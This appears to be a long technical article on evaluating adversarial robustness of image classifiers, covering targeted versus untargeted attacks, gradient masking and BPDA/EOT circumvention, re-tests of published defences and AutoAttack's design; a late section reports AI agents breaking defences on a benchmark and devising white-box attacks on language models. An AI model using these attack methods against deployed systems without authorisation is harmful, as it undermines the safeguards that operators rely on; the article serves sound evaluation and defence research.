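ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for every image. Suppose an attacker, within the perturbation budget, can make the model misclassify a photograph of a dog as any of five of them, all similar breeds. An untargeted attack succeeds if it reaches any one of the five. If the tester picks a target class at random, it has a 5/999 chance, or about 0.5%, of being one of them. In the other 99.5% of cases, every step of the attack pushes towards a class the image can't reach.

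The attack may cause a mistake other than the intended one, and Xie and colleagues counted those mistakes against the network. But such mistakes are accidental, because the attack raises the score of its target class rather than that of the wrong class that is easiest to reach. Their networks had another advantage in this test because they had also been trained against random-target attacks.

In *A New Ensemble Method for Concessively Targeted Multi-model Attack*, He, Wang and colleagues (2019) give a sense of how much the attacker's goal matters. They attacked a ResNeXt network with denoising blocks throughout (the same design as the competition winner) and two networks that were easier to fool. A single perturbation of at most 16/255 had to fool all three. They used 1,000 images that the networks classified correctly before the attack.

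In one version, the attack alternated between the three networks and targeted a chosen class on each. The denoising network then misclassified 5.0% of the images. In another, He and colleagues still alternated between the networks but accepted any wrong class on the denoising network, and its error rate rose to 69.8%. Their best combination raised it to 77.8%. Their most successful targeted attack produced the chosen class on this network 4.0% of the time. Because these attacks were split between three networks, an untargeted attack on the denoising network alone could well have caused even more errors.

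There is a reasonable case for testing with random targets. Kannan and colleagues, like Xie and colleagues, followed Athalye and colleagues' advice to use targeted attacks on ImageNet, since confusing two similar dog breeds is not a meaningful error. Engstrom and colleagues, who include Athalye, reply that this advice concerns the evaluation of attacks. An attack that can reach any chosen class is stronger than one that can only cause some error, but a defence that resists random targets achieves less than one that resists every wrong class.

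Untargeted accuracy treats confusing two terrier breeds as being as bad as confusing a terrier with a truck, so it can make a network look worse than it would be in use. Random-target accuracy leaves out the errors that are easiest to cause. Researchers usually define robustness by whether any allowed change produces a wrong answer, and the untargeted test is the right one for that definition.

### Untargeted attacks on the same networks

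Dong and colleagues' benchmark included untargeted white-box attacks of up to 20 gradient steps on 1,000 ImageNet images. The feature denoising network was clearly the most robust of the eight models. The other seven were an undefended network, two with other forms of adversarial training and four that altered or randomised the input. Dong and colleagues credit the result to PGD-based adversarial training. Their comparison did not include Xie and colleagues' ResNet-152 without denoising blocks, so it does not allow a separate estimate of the blocks' contribution.

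Qin and colleagues made the missing comparison by attacking both published ResNet-152 networks, with and without denoising blocks. They ran an untargeted attack on the first 1,000 images, with perturbations of up to 16/255. The attack increased the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct one, whereas Xie and colleagues had used the usual loss. It also used Adam, which adapts the size of each step to earlier gradients, rather than moving every pixel by a fixed amount. It ran for 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points, with a step size that shrank twice, and an image counted as a failure if any of the 20 runs succeeded.

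Qin and colleagues also trained their own versions of both networks for a budget of 4/255 and attacked these in the same way. Another attack on all four networks used random targets.

| Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Success rate of random-target attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | Without blocks | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | With blocks | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
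| 4/255 | Without blocks | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4/255 | With blocks | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |

The last column gives the share of images that the model classified as the attacker's chosen class, so a lower number is better for the defender. The 38.0% is an attack success rate and does not contradict the 42.6% accuracy that Xie and colleagues measured. Of the remaining images, some kept the correct label and others were classified as a third class.

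Targeted and untargeted attacks gave very different results on the same network. At 4/255, an attacker with a random target succeeded against the network with blocks only 0.4% of the time, yet the untargeted attack cut its accuracy from 69.7% to 38.9%. A 0.4% success rate corresponds to an average of about four reachable classes per image, out of 999. This estimate is rough because it is based on only four successes in 1,000 images, but it shows that an untargeted attacker needs few reachable classes to succeed. At 16/255, the average is about 380 classes, and almost every image is vulnerable to an untargeted attack.

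At 16/255 the network with blocks is 1.2 points ahead. With 1,000 images, the standard errors of the two scores are 0.83 and 0.77 points. Treating the two samples as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.83² + 0.77²) ≈ 1.13 points,

which gives a 95% interval from about −1.0 to +3.4 points. At 4/255 the network with blocks is 0.8 points behind, and the same calculation gives an interval from about −5.1 to +3.5 points. Neither result shows that the blocks help, and neither excludes a gain of 2 or 3 points.

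The true uncertainty is probably smaller because both networks were tested on the same images. At 16/255, 75 images survived the attack on the network with blocks and 63 on the other. The extra 12 would be fairly convincing evidence of a small gain if nearly all of the 63 were also among the 75, but could easily be chance if many of the 63 were different images. Telling which is true requires results for each image, which Qin and colleagues do not give. Testing on all 50,000 validation images would also settle it, by cutting the standard error of the difference to about 0.16 points, but the researchers used only 1,000 to save computation.

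Qin and colleagues' own training method, which encourages a smooth, nearly linear loss, reached 47.0% accuracy under attack at 4/255 with the same kind of ResNet-152. That is 7.3 points, or more than three standard errors, above the adversarially trained network without blocks. The test was therefore sensitive enough to detect an improvement of that size, but it showed no clear gain from the blocks at this budget. Because Qin and colleagues were promoting their own method, they had less reason to get the best out of the competing networks, although this would apply equally to the versions with and without blocks.

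### The MultiTargeted attack

An untargeted attack can fail because it pursues the wrong class. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, proposed a remedy. Write zᵢ for the score the network gives class i and y for the correct class. A common choice for untargeted PGD is the margin loss,

max over i ≠ y of (zᵢ − z_y).

It becomes positive as soon as any wrong class overtakes the correct one. At each step, the gradient comes only from the wrong class that is highest at that moment. MultiTargeted instead fixes one wrong class t for a whole run of PGD and raises

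z_t − z_y.

It then repeats this with another wrong class t, until it has tried all of them or a chosen number of the most likely ones. The attack is still untargeted, because it succeeds if any run produces an error.

Gowal and colleagues illustrate the difference with an input that consists of a single number and a network with three classes, of which class 0 is correct. Let u be the attacker's change as a fraction of the budget, from −1 to 1. The following numbers, chosen for illustration, give the same situation:

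z₁ − z₀ = −0.5 + 0.4u

z₂ − z₀ = −0.5 − 0.7u

Class 1 gains on the correct class as u increases, but it is still 0.1 behind at u = 1. Class 2 gains as u decreases and is 0.2 ahead at u = −1, so only decreasing u can fool the network.

The margin loss is the larger of z₁ − z₀ and z₂ − z₀, so its graph is a V with its lowest point at u = 0. If PGD starts to the right of 0, it follows the gradient to u = 1 and fails. If it starts to the left, it reaches u = −1 and succeeds. A random start is equally likely to fall on either side, so at least one of two runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. MultiTargeted uses one run for class 1 and one for class 2. The first fails, but the second succeeds from any starting point because z₂ − z₀ always rises to the left, so the success rate with two runs is 100%. Gowal and colleagues also show a more extreme case in which two ordinary runs succeed only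 25% of the time.

In a million repetitions of the experiment with random three-class linear classifiers, ordinary PGD with two runs found an adversarial example 96.16% of the time when one existed. It never failed when both wrong classes were reachable, but its success rate fell to 92.39% when only one was. Further experiments with more classes also showed that ordinary PGD is more likely to miss adversarial examples when the attacker can reach fewer classes.

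Their theorem extends the example to any number of pixels and classes. If every class score is a linear function of the image throughout the allowed region, and the region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), then MultiTargeted finds the strongest possible attack in C − 1 runs, where C is the number of classes. The usual perturbation budget gives a convex region.

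To see why, let w_t be the weights that turn the image into the score for class t. The difference z_t − z_y is linear, so it has no false peaks where PGD could get stuck. Leaving aside the limits of 0 and 255 on pixel values, the attacker maximises it by moving each value by the full ε in whichever direction helps, which gives

max over δ of (z_t − z_y) = (its value on the clean image) + ε‖w_t − w_y‖,

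where ‖·‖ adds up absolute values. The largest of these results over all t is also the largest value the margin loss can take, because the order of the two maximisations does not matter. PGD on the margin loss has no such guarantee. A maximum of several linear functions can have several peaks, and the starting point decides which of them PGD climbs.

The guarantee does not strictly apply to deep networks, because they are not linear. But adversarially trained networks are often close to linear near each image, so the attack should still work well on them. Gowal and colleagues' results fit this. On one of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy to 44.05%, while ordinary PGD lowered it to 44.51% with the same amount of computation. On Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, which is much less linear, ordinary PGD did slightly better, lowering accuracy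 to 88.21% compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted.

On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues attacked the two published ResNet-152 networks and one of their own, using the first 1,000 images and perturbations of up to 16/255. Their MultiTargeted attack ran 200 steps from 20 starting points for each target class. They limited the targets to the highest-scoring wrong classes because trying all 999 would have taken too much computation, and they gave ordinary PGD the same total number of runs. With two or more targets, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy further than PGD did on all three networks. The network with denoising blocks appeared more robust than the one without under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

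Gowal and colleagues offer an explanation based on their example. Xie and colleagues had shown that the blocks help against attacks with random target classes, which suggests that attacks can reach fewer wrong classes when the network has the blocks. Ordinary PGD is then more likely to move towards a class it can't reach and so miss adversarial examples that exist. The blocks would have reduced the number of ways to fool the network without much reducing the number of images on which it can be fooled. By the same reasoning, part of the 1.2-point lead that Qin and colleagues measured may come from their attack, which also used the margin loss.

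This reading is also consistent with both sets of results. Gowal and colleagues note that their finding may not conflict with that of Xie and colleagues, because they tested untargeted attacks while Xie and colleagues tested attacks with random targets. A defence that removes many of the classes an attacker can reach would help against an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer, but it offers little protection against one who is content with any error.

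The two DeepMind studies are not independent, because Gowal and Qin worked on both, and both used the same two published networks and the first 1,000 images. The "on a par" result is also subject to the same sampling error as before, so a small difference in either direction is still possible.

### Is 16/255 a sensible budget?

After every network fell below 8% at 16/255, Qin and colleagues questioned the budget as well as the defences. An adversarial change is supposed to leave the picture looking essentially the same to a person, but in images attacked at this budget they found what looked like parts of other objects laid over the original. In a photograph of a bobsled, for example, the attack had removed the curb at the side of the track and drawn faint images on the white background. They suspect that 16/255, which had become the usual budget for ImageNet, is too large, and they call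 for a closer discussion of what robustness on ImageNet should mean.

If an attack has erased part of a scene and drawn something else in its place, a new label is not clearly a mistake. An accuracy of 7.5% may then understate how well the network handles images that a person would still recognise. It is unclear by how much, because Qin and colleagues support their view with examples rather than a test of how people label the attacked images. Their examples also come from a network trained with their own method, and attacks on other networks may look different.

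The objection weakens both the untargeted results, which count against feature denoising, and the original evidence for it. Xie and colleagues measured their white-box gains at 16/255, and the black-box tests and the competition allowed 32/255. The objection hardly applies at 4/255, where the only direct comparison is by Qin and colleagues. Their network with denoising blocks scored 38.9%, and the one without scored 39.7%. The clean accuracies there were also closer together, at 69.7% and 69.2%. One possible reason is that training at 4/255 strains the capacity of a ResNet-152 less than training at 16/255 does, which leaves added components less to contribute. This is only a guess, because the comparison used 1,000 images and one network of each kind.

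AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, could have been a more standard test of these networks, but nobody appears to have published an AutoAttack score for them. The untargeted evaluations from 2019 are still the most demanding published tests of them.

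## Components that hide gradients

Some components mask their gradients, so they do much better under an ordinary gradient attack but fail completely under a slightly different one. Feature denoising does not mask its gradients, because an attacker can differentiate every operation in the block. It lost most of its apparent advantage when researchers changed the attacker's goal.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. These seven hid gradients through operations with no useful derivative, randomness, or very deep computation. The researchers broke six of them completely and one partially, each within the threat model its designers had chosen. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training.

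### Operations with no useful derivative

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. Values of 109, 110 and 111 all become 96, so the derivative is zero and PGD has no direction to step in. But an attacker with a budget of 4/255 can raise 110 to 114, which the defence rounds to 128, so a change of 4 in the input becomes a change of 32 after rounding.

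Athalye and colleagues get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image forward through the real defence, rounding included, but replaces the awkward operation with a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. If a preprocessor g returns something close to its input, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which gives

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u) at u = g(x),

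where f is the classifier. In the example, the attacker computes the gradient at the rounded value, 96. If it favours a brighter pixel, the attacker raises the original value by 1 at each step. The classifier's input stays the same until the value passes 112, and then it jumps.

BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD because its approximate gradient is slightly wrong at every step. If g changes the image too much for the identity to work as an approximation, the attacker can train a small network to imitate g and differentiate that network instead. The forward pass must still use g itself. Against one of the nine defences, using the network in both the forward and backward passes did not work at all.

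### Randomness

A defence that crops, resizes or otherwise alters its input at random gives a different gradient each time. A perturbation that works for one random draw may fail on the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws, which works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[ L(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(tᵢ(x)).

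Here t is the random transformation and t₁ to tₙ are separate draws of it.

Suppose the gradient entry for one pixel is normally distributed across random draws, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw gives the correct sign 58% of the time. The average of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 0.1 and gives the correct sign about 98% of the time, but it takes 100 times the computation per step.

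Fewer draws are often enough. Stochastic activation pruning, one of the nine defences, randomly sets some of the network's activations to zero. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaged the gradient over 10 draws at each one, and reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of about 8/255.

### Very deep or unstable computation

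The backward pass multiplies together the derivatives of successive operations. If each of 1,000 operations multiplies the gradient by 0.9, the result is about 10⁻⁴⁶, which is too small to store in single precision. A factor of 1.1 gives about 10⁴¹, which is too large.

Defences that run a network many times in a loop can hide gradients. PixelDefend used a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one before classification. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255 and dismissed attacks on the whole system, partly because the gradients would vanish. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating the loop, and accuracy fell to 9%. For other defences of this kind, they searched over a new variable z instead of pixels. A smooth function h turns z into an image that the loop g leaves unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z) and the attacker can skip the loop.

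Gradients can also disappear when there is no defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary classifiers to tell marked from blank bubbles on scanned ballots. Standard white-box attacks failed on their convolutional networks because numerical instability turned the gradients into zeros. With two classes, if the correct class's score is higher by m, the usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient contains a factor of roughly e⁻ᵐ. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it still works when the gradient is tiny. But once m passes about 104, single-precision arithmetic rounds the factor to zero, which leaves PGD no direction to follow. *Busting the Paper Ballot* replaced this loss with one based on the difference between the two scores, which does not have this factor, and the attacks worked.

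### ImageNet defences that fell to 0%

Two of the nine ICLR defences were claimed to work on ImageNet. Guo and colleagues proposed five ways of transforming an image before classification: cropping and rescaling, reducing colour levels, JPEG compression, dropping random pixels and smoothly filling the gaps, and "quilting", which rebuilds the image from patches of clean images. Their strongest versions kept over 60% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against cropping, BPDA with the identity function against JPEG and colour reduction, and both together against pixel dropping and quilting. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the model predicted the attacker's chosen class every time.

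The other defence came from a group led by Cihang Xie, who later led the work on feature denoising. It enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width r between 299 and 330 and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel square. Each r allows (332 − r)² positions, for a total of 12,528 combinations. The designers' strongest attack targeted a small fixed set of combinations, and the network still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had got right before the attack. They considered an attack on many more combinations computationally impossible. EOT only needs a new random sample at each step, and it reduced this accuracy to 0.0%. Athalye and colleagues counted an image as broken only if the network misclassified it in all ten random trials.

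Liao and colleagues' denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network, so its failure did not involve hidden gradients. Their preferred version scored 75.2% at 4/255 and 69.2% at 16/255, but only against attacks designed for the classifier alone. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran unmodified PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. Accuracy fell to 0% at 4/255, and every targeted attack succeeded. They also tested Pixel Deflection, which replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image. Attacking that defence did require BPDA, which also reduced accuracy to 0%.

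| ImageNet defence | Claimed accuracy | Re-tested accuracy | Budget | What the original test lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest input transformations | over 60% | 0% | total change about 1% of the image's size | a stand-in gradient and averaging |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% | about 8/255 | averaging over fresh draws |
| Liao and colleagues' denoiser | 75.2% | 0% | 4/255 | an attack that included the denoiser |

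### Components inside the network

The same problems arise when the unusual operation is inside the network. K-winners-take-all replaces the usual activation function with one that keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, activations of (2.00, 1.99, 0.30) become (2.00, 0, 0). A tiny change to the image might make the activations (1.99, 2.00, 0.30), which become (0, 2.00, 0). Before that change, the gradient carries no information about the second activation, even though it is about to become the largest. Such switches happen constantly in a deep network, so the loss jumps and its slope at any one point is a poor guide to its value nearby.

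The designers intended this effect. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented the defence on CIFAR-10 in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that their attack used 400 PGD steps and an averaging technique to estimate the gradient better. Although this network contains no randomness, averaging helps because it smooths out the jumps in the loss and reveals its general slope.

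"Ensemble everything everywhere" (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) feeds the network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found that the randomness and the way of combining predictions masked the gradients. With standard adaptive techniques, they removed most of the claimed robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Neither this re-test nor the one of k-winners-take-all used ImageNet, but both exposed flaws in how the components work, so larger images would not fix them.

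### Warning signs

Some symptoms of hidden gradients show up in the test results, before anyone knows the cause. Most of these come from Athalye and colleagues' list:

- **Accuracy survives an unlimited budget.** An attacker who may change anything can replace the photograph with a picture of something else, so accuracy should reach zero. The ballot classifiers kept some accuracy even then.
- **Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, scored 80% on CIFAR-10 under its designers' white-box attack, but adversarial examples borrowed from another network cut that to 67%.
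- **One step works better than many.** The longer attack has probably got stuck.
- **Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.** Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- **A larger budget does not help the attacker.**
- **Accuracy does not fall as the number of steps increases.** This sign needs care, because accuracy also levels off once an attack has done all it can, as it did with the feature denoising networks. It is more suspicious if accuracy is high after a few steps and never moves.

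Passing these checks is weak evidence of robustness. Athalye and colleagues warn that the checks may not detect every case of masking. The checks also help little when an attack has good gradients but targets a class it can't reach.

### Compression and purification in 2025 and 2026

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an ImageNet picture before classification. One codec, Hyperprior, shows several of the warning signs. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 behind three of the codecs at an attack budget of 4/255, mostly with 10 attack steps.

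| Attack | Hyperprior | JPEG | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.73% | 70.30% | 61.72% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 48.76% | 65.68% | 59.80% |
| PGD with the codec's own gradients | 78.84% | 8.72% | 35.88% |
| BPDA, identity function | 10.94% | 18.70% | 56.36% |
| BPDA, trained stand-in | 0.98% | 5.19% | 47.62% |

The Hyperprior codec appears completely robust when attacked through its own gradients, with accuracy still at 77.84% after 400 steps at 16/255. Räber and colleagues got almost the same accuracy when they replaced its gradient with random numbers, so the real gradient was useless to the attacker. When they instead used the gradient of a small network trained to imitate the codec, accuracy fell below 1%.

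Attacks on the CRDR codec were stronger when they used its own gradients than when they used either stand-in, the opposite of the Hyperprior result. CRDR has a realism setting that controls how far it fills in lost detail with plausible invented texture, such as leaves on a tree. In a longer test on 5,000 images, accuracy at the high-realism setting fell from 36.10% after 10 steps to 19.22% after 400, with most of the drop in the first 100. At the low-realism setting it fell to 7.68%. Clean accuracy was also higher at the high-realism setting, at 62.02% against 46.14%, but this does not explain the whole gap, because accuracy under attack was 31% of clean accuracy at high realism and 17% at low realism.

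Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes the defence harder to attack and that this is not due to gradient masking. The evidence for the first claim is good, but the second is less certain. At both settings, the loss around an image varied about six times as much with CRDR as with the bare classifier, and they concede that some masking may be present. The attacks with stand-ins used 10 steps by default, although the ordinary attack became much stronger with more steps. A longer attack that combined several methods could well reduce accuracy below 19%.

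The defence also compares less well with adversarial training than its 10-step score suggests. Räber and colleagues list CRDR at 35.88% under a 10-step attack and an adversarially trained network at 33.20%, but CRDR lost almost half of its accuracy under the longer attack. CRDR offers some protection to an ordinary classifier, but when they put it in front of 11 of the most robust models on RobustBench, all adversarially trained, it made every one of them less accurate.

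Diffusion purification also rebuilds the image, using a generative model that removes noise in many small steps. The process is random and very deep, so attacking it takes a lot of computation. One such defence took more than an hour to process 100 images, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), Kassis and colleagues found that the robustness of these defences collapsed once the attack used correct gradients and enough random draws. In a small test by Räber and colleagues, one of them had about 20% accuracy at 8/255. The time and computation an attack needs should not count as robustness because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, two defences may be equally robust even if attacking one takes ten times as long.

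In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) try to build a random defence that withstands gradient averaging. They put four small learned filters in front of a fixed classifier and use them at random. They train the filters to have gradients that point in different directions, so that the gradients partly cancel when an attacker averages them. On ImageNet at 4/255, they report 50.12% accuracy for a ResNet under AutoAttack combined with EOT, and 0% for JPEG compression under their adaptive attacks.

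Most of that robustness depends on the conflict between gradients. Without the training terms that separate them, accuracy under adaptive PGD was 3.70% instead of 53.78%. This looks a lot like gradient masking. Guesmi and Shafique argue that it isn't, because the gradients are smooth and correctly predict small changes in the loss, but gradients can be correct at each point and still not lead an attacker to an adversarial example. Their theorem limits how well a perturbation made against one filter works on the others, and does not cover an attacker who optimises against all four together.

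Their comparison with adversarial training may also favour the new defence. The adversarially trained ResNet in their tests scored 16.32% under 40-step PGD, about half the 33.20% that Räber and colleagues list for another, although the two attacks were not identical.

### Why adaptive attacks take expert work

In 2017, almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr and colleagues still substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, using only existing techniques. The designers had often tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defence.

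For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and the code, guessed why the original test might have failed, and wrote an attack to check the guess. Much of the work went into choosing the loss function. A poor one can reach its maximum at an image that the network still classifies correctly, so even a perfect search can fail. Some defences also combine several parts, and the attacker has to work out which one matters. The final attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. They therefore conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". A fixed suite such as AutoAttack can't tailor its attacks to each defence in this way.

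A weak attack can also spoil adversarial training, because the network doesn't learn to resist adversarial examples that the attack can't find. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. With thermometer encoding, for example, the accuracy of an adversarially trained network fell from 80% to 30% under BPDA, while adversarial training alone reached roughly 50%. The encoding had made the network less robust, although the original test had shown a gain of 30 points.

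### AI agents as attackers

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether a language model that can read code, run it and revise its approach could do some of this work. It contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The model has to produce adversarial versions of 1,000 images. The researchers count a defence as broken if its accuracy on these images falls below half its clean accuracy, which is more lenient than requiring zero accuracy.

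The agent first runs the defended network, then makes it differentiable, tries a one-step attack, and finally builds a multi-step attack. In March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best on the published defences.

| Stage | Published defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Network runs correctly | 31 |
| Usable gradients | 22 |
| One-step attack works | 13 |
| Multi-step attack breaks the defence | 11 |

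In half of the 40 failures, the model could not get the defended network to run in the required form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version did not have. Other failures were more like the problems that human testers face. In one case, the model replaced a non-differentiable operation with a stand-in whose gradient was the sum of the input pixels. When a multi-step attack failed because of hidden gradients, the model never correctly identified a fix. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

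Scores rose quickly, and in the conference version of the benchmark, published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences. Their best combination of agents broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones. The gap suggests that messy research code was still a large part of the difficulty.

These appear to be the latest published scores on the benchmark, and the models tested are well over a year old. Models have since become much better at long programming tasks, so current agents would probably break considerably more defences. Agents have also begun to devise their own attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help produced white-box attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods. They did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on. Such a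 library already exists for image classifiers, since researchers have published working code for many of the attacks described here.

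## The common attack suite, step by step

An expert must design an adaptive attack for each defence, and two experts may get different results for the same one. Ranking many defences requires a test that gives the same result whoever runs it. Before 2020, researchers who proposed a defence usually chose the attack themselves, along with its loss, step size, number of steps and number of restarts. A weak attack made the defence look more robust than it was, so two papers could both report 55% robust accuracy for networks that differed greatly in robustness.

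Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They blamed the lack of a procedure that works without retuning for each defence, and built AutoAttack to provide one. They recommend it as the minimum test for any new defence, but do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) describes other gaps in earlier shared tests. The competitions of 2017 and 2018 had deadlines, so they could not test later defences. RobustML, a website that collects claims of robustness, relied on volunteers to attack the listed defences, and too few did. Critics faulted DEEPSEC, another benchmark, for averaging accuracy across attacks. If one attack leaves a network with 80% accuracy and another leaves it with 0%, the average is 40%, even though an attacker using the second attack always succeeds.

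### Four attacks in sequence

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

| Order | Attack | What it uses | Class it aims for | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | gradients | any wrong class | 100 steps |
| 2 | Auto-PGD, difference-of-logits-ratio loss | gradients | each of 9 chosen classes | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| 3 | FAB | gradients | each of 9 chosen classes | 9 runs of 100 steps |
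| 4 | Square Attack | class scores only | any wrong class | up to 5,000 queries |

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Each attack therefore runs only on the images that all earlier attacks failed on, which saves computation.

Croce and colleagues publish a 50-image code example with RobustBench. It first runs PGD, which left 58% accuracy, and then a shortened AutoAttack with two attacks. The network classified 46 of the images correctly before any attack. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy made it misclassify 19 of those, leaving 27, or 54% of the 50. Auto-PGD with the other loss then attacked only those 27 and succeeded on one more, which lowered robust accuracy to 52%.

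### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size. Large steps move quickly across the allowed range but overshoot good solutions, while small steps refine a solution but may never get far from the starting point. When Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps, the loss levelled off after relatively few steps at almost every step size, so running many steps is poor evidence that an attack is strong.

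Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the perturbation budget and halves it when progress slows. It also adds momentum, so part of each move carries over into the next:

vₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ)) )

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 (vₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

Here η is the current step size, and Π again moves values back inside the budget. Suppose a colour value is 120 in the clean image and the budget is 4/255, so η starts at 8. The value was 119 one step ago and is 121 now, and the gradient is positive. A full step gives 129, which Π cuts to 124. The new value is 121 + 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 123.75.

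The attack reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the steps, and the gaps then shrink by 3 percentage points each time until they reach 6. With 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
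- The attack kept its step size at the last checkpoint and has not improved on its best loss since then.

For example, if only 12 of the first 22 steps raised the loss, the step size drops from 8 to 4, and the attack restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. If 15 of the next 19 steps (79%) raise the loss, the step size stays at 4. By step 57, perhaps 13 of the last 16 steps have raised the loss, but a few sharp falls have cancelled the gains. The 75% condition would not reduce the step size here, because it compares each step only with the one before. The other condition does, and the step size falls to 2.

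The long first stretch lets the attack explore the allowed range before it settles on one region. Because the checkpoints scale with the total number of steps, a longer run also explores for longer.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at three step sizes each, on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of them. Most of the exceptions were defences with masked gradients, where PGD did best with huge steps that act almost like a random search.

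### Why the scale of the logits matters

The scores a network computes for each class are called logits. To calculate the usual loss, cross-entropy, the network first turns the logits zᵢ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and L = −log p_y,

where y is the correct class. The gradient with respect to the image is

∇ₓ L = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓ zᵢ.

Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant leaves the predicted class unchanged, because the highest score stays the highest. But it pushes p_y towards 1 and all the other probabilities towards 0, so every term in the gradient shrinks. The following example has four classes, with the correct class first:

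| Multiplier | Logits | 1 − p_y | Difference-of-logits-ratio loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 0.17 | −0.67 |
| 10 | 40, 20, 10, 0 | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −0.67 |
| 100 | 400, 200, 100, 0 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | −0.67 |

At a multiplier of 10, single-precision arithmetic rounds p_y to exactly 1, which removes the first term of the gradient. At 100, the other probabilities are also too small to store, so the whole gradient becomes zero, as it did with the ballot classifiers. The network is still as easy to fool as it was before.

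The difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR, avoids this by dividing one difference between logits by another:

DLR = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the example, this is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1) = −0.67. A multiplier of 100 gives −200/300, the same value. Since the loss is the same for every image, its gradient is the same too. Adding a constant to all the logits makes no difference either, because the constant cancels out in both differences. DLR becomes positive only when the network misclassifies the image.

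The targeted version puts the target's logit z_t in the numerator and changes the denominator:

−( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 ).

Without the change, a target in third place would make the numerator and denominator equal, so the loss would be −1 for every nearby image and its gradient would be zero.

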